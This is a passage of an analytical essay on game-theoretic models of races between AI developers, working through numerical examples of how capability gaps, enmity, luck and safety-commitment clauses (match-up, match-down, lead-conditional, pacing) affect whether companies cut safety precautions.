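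*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. That makes sense if a developer expects the same danger whoever wins. A developer that thinks its rivals are at least as reckless as it is will not slow down just because it is persuaded that a disaster would be worse than it thought. In the older model, a laggard that cuts its safety to overtake makes the disaster more likely, so it has a reason to care how bad the disaster would be.

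Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study another method, in which companies promise that whoever wins will donate a share of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner must give away half, and each company values a donated dollar at 80 cents. Winning is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. With an original enmity of 0.8, losing is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Losing is now worth 56% as much as winning, up from 20%, so effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44. At a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. But the companies would have to believe the promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt attempts to enforce it.

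### Whether skill or risk-taking decides the race

The higher the maximum capability μ, the more skill and resources matter compared with cutting corners. A developer can gain at most 1 point by abandoning all precautions. If μ is 5, capability gaps are often larger than 1 point, so a laggard usually can't catch up by taking risks. If μ is 0.5, a developer with no precautions beats any developer with complete precautions, however capable.

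For two developers with *e* = 0.8, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a disaster risk, averaged over many possible races, of 79% when μ is 0.5 and 15% when μ is 5. Once the gap is known, μ has no further effect on the leader's choice.

It is hard to say which case is closer to the AI industry. Amodei has remarked that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but nobody knows how long adequate precautions would take for systems that don't exist yet. A three-month lead would be ample if the precautions took two months, but small if they took three years. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, but they suggest directing research towards approaches that give little advantage to risk-takers.

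### If the better-placed developer can lose

In the original model, the developer with the higher score always wins. This is why both developers abandon all precautions when they are tied, even though each would much rather lose safely than have a disaster. As long as both still take some precautions, either can win by cutting slightly more of them than the other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a probability. Their decisiveness parameter, *m*, controls how reliably a higher score wins. At *m* = 0, both developers are equally likely to win, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original. At *m* = 5, a developer that scores 0.2 more than its rival wins 73% of the time. The table below compares the original model with the solution to their equations at *m* = 5, again with *e* = 0.8.

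| Capability gap | Certain winner: leader's safety | Certain winner: laggard's safety | *m* = 5: leader's safety | *m* = 5: laggard's safety | *m* = 5: chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 47% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 39% |

Luck makes a close race much safer, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory. It also makes the size of the lead less important. As the lead grows from 0 to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls by 11 percentage points, compared with 50 points without luck.

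The laggard's behaviour changes too, becoming slightly less careful as it falls behind. It wins 41% of the time at a gap of 0.2, so its carelessness now causes some of the disasters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence that people behave this way. Participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. The finding was exploratory, and the estimated effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Each player also bore the risk individually, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a shared disaster.

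Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent far more money on speeding up the work. If AI developers can predict what they will gain from more computing power, their race may be closer to the decisive end, where the original model's warning is most relevant.

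### If developers can only race or pause

The original model also lets the leader adjust its safety by tiny amounts. Roussel and colleagues allow only two choices, pausing, which is completely safe, or racing, which carries a 15% risk of disaster, and they keep the winner uncertain. Under these assumptions, the leader may pause while the laggard races, an outcome they call "Subversion".

Suppose the gap is 0.2, the winner takes everything, and a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. At the lowest level of uncertainty illustrated, the leader wins 88% of the time if both race. If it pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 62%, but it removes the danger from its own system. Its expected payoff is therefore higher from pausing (0.51) than from racing (0.45). If the leader pauses, the laggard expects 0.21 from racing and only 0.12 from pausing too, so it races. All of the remaining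 danger comes from the laggard, which reverses the original result.

### If developers can respond to each other

Developers in a one-shot race cannot match each other's safeguards. Alder and Birch choose once and at the same time, so Alder cannot watch Birch improve its safeguards and then improve its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers might reach the same result gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the other's cuts. But developers that can respond to each other's cuts can also respond to restraint, which is why Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time.

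A larger lead may also be less safe when states can choose when to deploy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles by deploying early. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to gamble to have a chance of winning. The original model cannot produce this result, because its laggard never wins.

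### If the loser can also cause a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can cause harm. In practice, a trailing developer may test and release dangerous models long before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of the overall safety level. Each developer then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. When developers don't know anyone's capabilities and *e* is 0.8, giving the loser's precautions equal weight makes developers up to 40% less careful than when only the winner's precautions count.

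A shared danger can also keep developers moving too fast even when they have no enmity. In the original model, everyone chooses complete safety at *e* = 0. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies, any of which can cause a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three. Each goes too fast because it wants to win and because it ignores the danger it creates for the others.

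In Gan's illustrative figures, whether the contest to win or the ignored danger to others adds more risk depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. At a 25% chance, it closes 69%. Removing the contest closes less of the gap if the ignored danger is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the more dangerous case and 44% in the less dangerous one, where the ignored danger accounts for more. Lower enmity would therefore help, but companies that didn't care who won could still develop faster than was good for them collectively.

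### If some safety pays for itself

In the original model, every precaution slows the developer down, but some precautions may instead attract customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay the provider more for a safer model. Competition among those companies generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

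Suppose customers demand enough safety that a developer can provide the first 0.3 of safety without losing ground in the race. With *e* = 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25: the 0.3 that loses it no ground, plus 0.2 offset by its lead. Two tied developers would stop cutting safety at 0.3 instead of 0.

Customers probably won't pay for every precaution. They have good reason to want a model that follows instructions and protects their data, but less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Catastrophic misuse fits that description, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses mainly concern safeguards against it. For those safeguards, the assumption that safety slows a developer down is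 still reasonable.

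## Who is tempted to defect once a clause is in place

A matching clause requires developers to be more careful than they would choose to be in a race. Whether they comply depends on what each could gain by defecting. In the one-shot race, that gain depends on who is ahead and by how much.

### What the leader and the laggard gain by cutting

This illustrative calculation adds a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model and is not a result they published. It uses the earlier race, in which Alder leads Birch by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. Without a clause, Alder chooses a safety level of 0.25.

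If both take complete precautions, Alder has no reason to defect. It is already winning, so cutting precautions would only make its own system more dangerous. Birch has a strong reason to defect, because it can win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, which leaves Alder with about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| Outcome | Alder (leader) | Birch (laggard) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without a clause | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
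| Both completely safe | 1 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Alder completely safe, Birch cuts | 0.16 | 0.8 | 20% |

Birch gains *e* − Δ = 0.6 by defecting. Compared with the race, mutual restraint is worth 0.75 to Alder and 0.15 to Birch. Each developer's payoffs are scaled to its own value of winning, so these figures don't mean that Alder gains five times as much money. But Birch's own two figures share a scale, and defecting would add four times as much to its payoff as restraint did.

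Alder therefore has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. It does best by keeping its safeguards if Birch does (1 versus 0.25) and by cutting them if Birch cuts (0.25 versus 0.16). Birch's position is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because it wants to cut when Alder is careful and gains nothing from restraint when Alder isn't. A clause that changes only one developer's incentives can fail if both are tempted to defect, but it can work here as long as it changes Birch's.

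### Four ways to arrange the promises

Suppose Alder promises complete safety whatever Birch does. Birch cuts safety and wins, and Alder gets 0.16, less than it would have got by racing. But the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 20%, because Birch has to be only slightly faster than a very careful rival and so can be fairly careful itself. A second laggard close behind Birch would undo most of this reduction, since the two would race each other. If the gap is below about 0.14, Alder also prefers this arrangement to the race. At a gap of 0.1, for example, it gets 0.18 by letting Birch win and 0.125 by racing.

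A match-down clause lets Alder respond if Birch cuts its safeguards, and we assume for now that Alder sees the cut in time. If Birch drops to 0.5, Alder can drop to just under 0.7 and still win. Birch then gets about 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, less than the 0.2 it had. If the two keep responding to each other until they are back in the original race, Birch gets only 0.05, so either way it has no reason to cut first.

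Alder's threat is credible because carrying it out is in Alder's interest. It would rather win with a safety level of 0.7 than get 0.1 by letting Birch win at 0.5. Nobody has to enforce the clause, which mainly lets Birch know in advance what to expect.

OpenAI's match-down clause also requires the company's safeguards to stay stronger than the careless rival's. Alder could meet this requirement and still win, since it can be up to 0.2 safer than Birch without losing. A laggard that met it could never overtake the leader, because a developer that is both less capable and more careful than its rival always has the lower score.

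Now suppose that only Birch makes a promise, using a match-up clause. If Alder believes the promise, it can take complete precautions without fear of losing. Birch still loses the race, but its payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.2 because Alder no longer skimps on safety. Birch therefore benefits from its promise even though Alder has promised nothing.

However, Birch can then gain 0.6 by breaking its promise. It will keep the promise only if it would lose more than that by breaking it, for instance through fines or the departure of customers and staff. Alder still doesn't need much confidence in Birch to rely on it. If Birch keeps its promise with probability *p*, Alder expects *p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) by relying on it and 0.25 by racing, so relying on Birch is better once *p* exceeds about 11%.

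Askell and colleagues list conditions that favour cooperation, including low exposure (losing little if the other side doesn't reciprocate) and low advantage (gaining little by not reciprocating). Alder meets both, since being betrayed would leave it only 0.09 worse off than the race would, and it gains nothing by betraying Birch. Birch does not meet the low-advantage condition.

If both developers hold clauses, the payoffs are again 1 and 0.2, but the arrangement is more stable. Suppose that if Birch cuts its safeguards, Alder notices and responds in time with probability *r*, returning both developers to the original race. Birch then expects 0.8(1 − *r*) + 0.05*r* from cutting, which is less than 0.2 only if *r* is above 80%. If Birch also faced a penalty of 0.3 for breaking a match-up clause, *r* would only need to be above 40%.

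Alder's response provides most of the deterrence in this arrangement, and Birch's promise helps when that response is unreliable. Without a penalty, the required probability of a timely response equals the developer's enmity, *e*, whatever the gap. A developer with an enmity of 0.5 is therefore deterred if it expects a timely response half the time. At an enmity of 1, no response can deter the laggard, because it considers losing safely no better than a disaster.

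A lead-conditional clause would change nothing in this example, because it would require at most that Alder spend its lead of 0.2 on precautions, and Alder would choose 0.25 even without the clause.

### How temptation changes with the gap

The table below repeats the calculation for other gaps, again with an enmity of 0.8. "Gain from cutting" is what a developer gains by defecting from complete mutual safety. "Gain from restraint" is how much better complete mutual safety is than the race.

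| Capability gap | Leader's gain from cutting | Laggard's gain from cutting | Leader's gain from restraint | Laggard's gain from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.175 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two tied developers are both completely safe, each wins half the time. With a payoff of 1 for winning and 0.2 for losing, each expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Either could win by cutting safety slightly and expect almost 1, a gain of almost *e*/2, or 0.4. A clause between tied developers therefore has to restrain both, and each must be able to respond to the other.

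When one developer edges ahead, it is no longer tempted to defect, while the laggard's temptation jumps to almost 0.8. The laggard gains twice as much from cutting safety as a tied developer does because it would otherwise certainly lose. As the gap widens, the laggard has to cut more deeply to overtake, so defecting becomes less attractive. At a gap of 0.8, it would have to accept a safety level of 0.2 to win, and it would get the same 0.2 by losing to a safe leader. Neither developer is then tempted, but the leader would be completely safe even without a clause.

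Clauses are most valuable when the race is close, which is also when the trailing developer has the most to gain by breaking them. The trailing developer gets only a small share of the benefit unless it is tied with the leader.

### Why this is not an ordinary stag hunt

Once Alder can respond reliably, neither developer gains by defecting, and both prefer mutual safety to the race. In the symmetric stag hunt, doubt about the other player would still be a problem, but Alder's ability to respond removes most of it here. If Birch cuts its safeguards, Alder can return to the race and lose nothing, and Birch loses nothing by staying careful while it waits to see what Alder does. The rewards for cooperating are still very unequal.

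Experiments suggest that this inequality matters. Even in symmetric stag hunts, people often choose the less rewarding option. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier experiments with data from a new one. People cooperated more when cooperation was "risk dominant", meaning it was the better choice for someone who thought the other player was equally likely to cooperate or not. But risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

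Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, tested whether promises still work when the benefits are unequal. Both players gained from reaching the better equilibrium in one game, but only one player gained in the other, although the total payoff at each equilibrium was the same in both games. Players could state their intentions beforehand but were not bound by them. The table shows how often pairs reached the better equilibrium in the last five of 15 rounds.

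| Messages before play | Both players gain | Only one player gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% |
| From one player | 90% | 27% |
| From both players | 51% | 28% |

The main problem in the unequal game was that fewer people proposed the better equilibrium, 38% to 48% compared with 92% in the equal game. Surprisingly, the players who stood to gain proposed it less often than those who didn't. Broken promises were less of a problem, since when one player sent a message, both players followed it at least 80% of the time.

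Agranov's unequal game resembles a race with maximum enmity, where the laggard gets nothing from mutual restraint, whereas Birch gains 0.15. The experiment was also small, with roughly 20 people in each version, and players changed partners every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Still, it suggests that a laggard may never offer a match-up clause even if it would keep one, and that two promises may not work better than one. When both players sent messages, they chose the better equilibrium only if both messages proposed it, so a single hesitant message could prevent cooperation.

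Inequality can also slow agreement among people who meet repeatedly. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?* describes experiments by Wang, Couto, Hilbe and colleagues in which unequal players began with mismatched expectations and took longer to coordinate. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, point to a conflict between fairness and efficiency. Equal players who meet repeatedly can reach an outcome that is both fair and efficient, but unequal players may have to choose between the two. In the worked example, complete mutual safety is best for the public but gives the leader the whole victory.

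A leader could offer the laggard something in return. If both developers value a payment equally, Alder could promise Birch 0.6 after a safe win. Birch would then have 0.8, as much as it could get by defecting. Alder would keep 0.4, more than the 0.25 it would get from racing. At this enmity, the leader can afford such a payment at any gap below 0.8. *The IAEA Solution* describes a similar bargain between states, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when technological superiority is very valuable, it works only for some gaps.

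A large gap can also remove the stag hunt. In Roussel and colleagues' race-or-pause model, if the winner takes everything and uncertainty is at the lowest level they illustrate, the formulas allow a stag hunt only at gaps below about 0.13. Above that, fear of disaster strong enough to make the laggard honour a mutual pause would also make the leader pause alone. The problem is then restraining one particular state, and building mutual trust does little to help.

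### When the leader is tempted too

Alder is not tempted at all because of the rule that a leader with equal safeguards always wins. If luck also matters, a leader can improve its chances by cutting safeguards. The figures below show by how much, using Emery-Xu and colleagues' model and again assuming a moderately decisive race (*m* = 5).

| Capability gap | Leader's gain from cutting | Laggard's gain from cutting |
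|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | Almost 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |

The leader is now slightly tempted to defect when the race is close. The laggard's temptation changes more, falling from 0.6 to 0.10 at a gap of 0.2, because the laggard might win even if it is careful and lose even if it is reckless. The laggard also gains more from mutual restraint (0.16) than it could add by defecting, so a threat to return to the race works better. Alder would now need only about a 37% chance of responding in time, down from 80%.

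Luck also makes the laggard most tempted to defect at a moderate gap, where a careful laggard would probably lose but a less careful one has a real chance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a similar result for states with high enmity.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's profit can grow as its lead widens. When it does, the leader has another reason to cut safeguards, even if it is certain to win.

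*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study with 338 people, gives some support to this more complicated view of leaders. Players who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, but only if both players had chosen safely in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, being ahead slightly increased the estimated likelihood of choosing it again. A leader that got ahead by cutting corners may therefore keep doing so.

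The rival's last choice predicted a player's next choice better than position did. When two players were level and one had just developed safely, an unsafe choice by the other nearly doubled the odds that the first would switch to unsafe development. Players followed something like a match-down clause without having agreed to one. However, the experiment may exaggerate how reckless laggards are, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player that expected to lose could choose unsafe development at no risk.

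AI models don't consistently show the same pattern. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game and found that their responses to being ahead or behind differed greatly. Some models that could recite the rules were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, so their choices may not reflect a considered strategy.

### When the laggard gives up

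A laggard may also decide that catching up isn't worth the effort. Economists have studied this in patent races, where firms choose how much to spend on research rather than how careful to be. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. *Racing Under Uncertainty* extends their model to firms that may differ in other ways and finds a similar discouragement effect in some cases.

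In Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues' *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), even a tiny head start makes the follower drop out immediately if it has no way to jump ahead and both firms would lose money by competing to the end. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The follower foresees that it would have to give up then, so it gives up at the start to save its money.

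The follower stays in the race if it can jump ahead, which might happen through an early breakthrough or investment the leader doesn't notice in time. But as the leader's delay in observing its rival's research shrinks, the follower loses that chance and drops out again. A match-down clause relies on the same effect, because the follower has no reason to speed up if the leader will respond at once.

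Laboratory tests give only limited support to the theory. In Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2002), leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025) did find that average effort was highest when players were tied.

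A trailing company may also be less discouraged in a race over safety, because cutting safeguards is itself a way to jump ahead and can save money as well as time. A company that can't afford to outspend the leader may still be able to take more risks. In the worked example, Birch would give up only if overtaking also required at least 0.6 in money or effort. That is more plausible if a laggard needs a lot of extra computing power as well as weaker safeguards.

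### When the laggard fears disaster

Fear of disaster can also hold a laggard back, but it has to be stronger than the fear that would restrain an equal. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give how harmful a disaster would have to be for each state to honour a mutual pause. The results below again assume that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty is low, and they measure the harm as a multiple of the value of winning.

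| Capability gap | Leader honours the pause if disaster costs at least | Laggard honours the pause if disaster costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | Any cost | 3.6 |

If disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, two tied states will both honour a pause, but a state that is 0.1 behind will break it. The trailing state rarely wins by being careful, so it gives up little by taking a risk. It also faces the same 15% risk however far behind it is, whereas Birch has to cut more deeply as the gap grows. But the trailing state gains very little from racing when the gap is large, because it will probably lose anyway.

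Fear of a disaster may restrain developers only if they make their promises before they start racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts its pessimistic conclusion with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The RAND model describes developers that have not started racing, whereas in the pessimistic model each developer assumes its rival will accelerate, so waiting offers no protection. A believable clause might keep developers from starting to race, but it would do little to restrain a laggard already convinced that the leader was cutting corners.

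*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore recommends making developers liable for disasters. In the worked example, Birch's cut carries a 20% chance of disaster and gains it 0.6 times the value of winning, so a penalty that applied only after a disaster would have to be at least three times that value to cancel the gain. If the gap were 0.1, the penalty would have to be seven times the value of winning, because Birch could overtake with a smaller cut and a lower risk of disaster. A penalty for breaking the promise itself would need to be only 0.6 or 0.7 times the value of winning, and a court could impose it before a disaster, while the company still existed.

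## When a leader slows down while a laggard catches up

A penalty for breaking a promise has to come from outside the race. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies that care only about profit would ever slow down without such a penalty. They start from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for improving AI models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A leader can slow down first and then respond to what the laggard does, because each company can change its speed at any moment and see its rival's changes.

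### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (paused, keeping the capability it already has) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold represents the most capable system that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. With *g* = ½, safety work takes two months to cover what a racing firm builds in one. A firm on the threshold can stay there by pacing (advancing at speed *g*).

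A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters occur, either stays constant or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because a system already above the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold rises to its level.

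A firm with capability *A* earns profit at a rate of e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *B* is its rival's capability. Its own racing makes its profit grow at rate α (alpha), while its rival's racing makes it fall at rate β (beta). Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both firms discount later profits at rate *r*.

In the paper's main example, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½. Each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both race, and half as fast if both pace. These figures are illustrative and do not describe real companies. With *r* = 3, for instance, a dollar earned one unit of time from now is worth 5 cents today.

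### The pacing strategy

Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with a pacing strategy that gives firms different instructions depending on their position:

- A firm that is behind races until it is level.
- A firm that is ahead races to a distance above the threshold that it chooses, then waits for its rival. It pauses until the threshold reaches it and paces after that. The chosen distance can be zero, or the firm may find it best never to stop.
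- Two level firms race up to the threshold and then pace along it together. If they are already somewhat above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they race.

The strategy treats the two firms unequally because the risk to both depends only on how fast the more capable one moves. A laggard that speeds up earns more and adds no risk as long as it stays behind, so it has no reason to hold back.

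A leader above the threshold sometimes does best to race a little further before waiting, because it keeps the extra capability and the profit that comes with it. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which safety advances at 90% of top speed.

### Effective hazard and the three regions

Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and from any starting position neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy. Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on a number they call the effective hazard.

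The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the real hazard, which changes. In the example, the real hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. It is zero when a race starts from the threshold, but two racing firms have a 33% chance of disaster within half a unit of time and an 80% chance within one. The effective hazard for this race is 0.9.

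They compare this number with two cutoffs. The lower one, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. The upper one, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a firm gives up when it slows to the safety rate while its rival keeps racing.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and level firms on the threshold never pace permanently |
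| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not |

The middle region exists because each firm's progress hurts the other. A firm that slows down gives up some of its own growth, but it loses less to its rival if the rival slows down too. The region is (1 − *g*)β wide, which is 0.5 in the example.

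A promise to pace could matter most in the middle region, between the two cutoffs, where each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other, as in a stag hunt. Below the lower cutoff, a profit-seeking firm would break the promise. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold has reason to slow down at least briefly, even if its rival never will.

Greater danger, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favour pacing. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, but it reduces racing's growth advantage by more. If the hazard above the threshold were always 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other from 1 to 0.4, so constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

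### A small leader's decision

Suppose Alder and Birch are level and on the threshold. Pacing together forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times a firm's initial rate of profit to each, while racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448 times that rate, so both firms prefer pacing. If Alder broke away, Birch would fall behind and start racing too, so Alder would get only 0.3448 by continuing to race.

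Suppose Alder is on the threshold and Birch is 0.1 behind. If Alder paces while Birch races, the gap closes at a rate of ½ and Birch catches up after 0.2 units of time. Alder's profit doesn't grow during that period, because its own progress adds 2 × ½ = 1 to its growth rate and Birch's progress subtracts 1. If both had raced, Alder's profit would have risen by 22%.

Whether Alder gains by slowing down depends on what happens once Birch catches up. If both then pace, Alder gets about 0.370, more than the 0.3448 it would get from racing immediately. If Birch never slows down and Alder resumes racing once it has lost its lead, Alder gets 0.3396, less than if it had raced from the start, because it gave up its lead for only a short period of safety.

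The table applies the paper's formulas to other hazards, with the same lead of 0.1. The middle row is Fudenberg and Koh's example.

| Effective hazard | Both always race | Alder slows, then both pace | Alder slows, but Birch never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

Alder should race at a hazard of 0.3, whatever Birch intends, and slow down at 1.2, even if Birch never does. At 0.9, Alder's best choice depends on Birch.

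### Why the laggard catches up

Alder would do better still if it paced on the threshold and Birch advanced behind it at the same speed. Alder would then keep its lead without any danger, which would be worth 0.4 to it instead of 0.370. But Birch could earn more by speeding up, and this would create no risk until it drew level with Alder. When strategies depend only on the firms' current positions, Birch wouldn't have to fear punishment for having sped up earlier.

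Once the firms are level, Birch has a reason to stop racing, because any further advance would put it above the threshold and endanger its own profits. Catching up therefore gives Birch the same interest in safety that Alder already has. Letting Birch catch up also allows Alder to reward Birch's restraint without giving it money.

By the same formulas, slowing down and then pacing together raises Alder's payoff by 7% over constant racing and Birch's by 36%. In money, Birch's gain is more than three times as large, even though Alder starts with a higher profit. In the one-shot race, the leader received most of the benefit of mutual restraint because it kept the whole victory. Here the leader gives up its advantage and does only slightly better than it would by racing.

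A laggard should therefore welcome this arrangement, but a leader has only a modest reason to offer it. The leader also gives up its lead before it finds out whether the laggard will slow down.

### When a leader races on

A leader far above the threshold has less reason to wait, because the pause would last longer and reduce its profit, and its existing system would remain dangerous throughout. In the example, two firms that are both 0.2 above the threshold would need 0.4 units of time for safety to catch up, with a 23% chance of disaster in the meantime. If both were 0.65 above, they would need 1.3 units, and the chance of disaster would be 93%. From about that point, they would prefer to race and collect what profit they could.

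This conclusion is about profit, and the public might still prefer the pause. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as an end to the firms' earnings, and they note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

A leader gives up on waiting sooner than evenly matched firms do, because waiting also means losing its lead. The table shows the greatest distance above the threshold at which a leader in the example would still stop to let the laggard catch up.

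| Capability gap | Greatest distance at which the leader waits |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.29 | 0 |
| More than 0.29 | Never waits |

A leader with a bigger lead is less willing to wait, because its advantage would shrink for a long time before the laggard had any reason to join it in pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that widening the gap never makes a leader wait if it would have raced with a smaller lead. Above the upper cutoff, however, a leader exactly on the threshold waits no matter how large its lead is.

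### Comparison with a lead-conditional clause

A lead-conditional clause requires a developer to delay when its lead is large and releases it when the lead is small. In the middle region, a profit-seeking leader would do the opposite, slowing down when its lead was small and refusing to when it was large. This difference could count in the clause's favour, since a promise to do what the firm would do anyway adds nothing. But it also means the clause is most demanding when the firm has most to gain from breaking or rewriting it.

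The condition that releases the leader from its duty is a bigger problem. In the cooperative outcome, the leader and its rival both keep pacing their development after the lead has gone. A lead-conditional clause doesn't commit either developer to this. Anthropic's version lets the company resume development once it no longer believes its lead is significant, so its duty ends just before the period of mutual pacing that, in the model, makes slowing down worthwhile.

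If Alder followed such a clause and both firms raced afterwards, it would get 0.3396 with a duty that lasted until the firms were level, or 0.3418 with one that ended halfway through the catch-up period, because it would then lose less of its lead. Both are below 0.3448. The public would get a short delay before the danger began, and Alder would have a financial reason not to make the promise.

Having Birch adopt the same clause would not help. Once the firms were level, neither would have a lead, so neither would be required to wait. Anthropic's match-up clause for strong competitors could still apply then, but it does not commit anyone to a particular speed.

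A further sentence could add the missing promise: "When we are level, we will advance no faster than safety allows, provided that our competitors do the same." Fudenberg and Koh show that this promise can work between two level firms if each threatens to race forever once the other departs from the agreed pace. The threat resembles a match-down clause. It is believable when the hazard can never rise above a limit based on the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Above that limit, a firm would hurt itself by carrying out the threat.

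That result also covers firms with different profit functions, whereas the main model gives both firms the same one. Permanent pacing is possible only if each firm prefers it to racing at every capability level the two will pass through. If one firm would gain more from racing, perhaps because its customers care more about having the most capable model, permanent pacing is impossible even if the other firm is willing.

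The most profitable agreement is not always the safest. If the hazard is constant and the firms are patient enough, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in the middle region where the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. A promise to cooperate with a rival is therefore weaker than a promise to stay on the threshold.

### Spending a lead on safety

In the model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a pause only gives it time to catch up. If Alder has a six-month lead and stops completely, Birch draws level in six months. With *g* = ½, the threshold rises in that time by as much as a racing firm builds in three months. The lead alone is therefore enough to reach safety only if Alder starts no more than three months of racing progress above the threshold.

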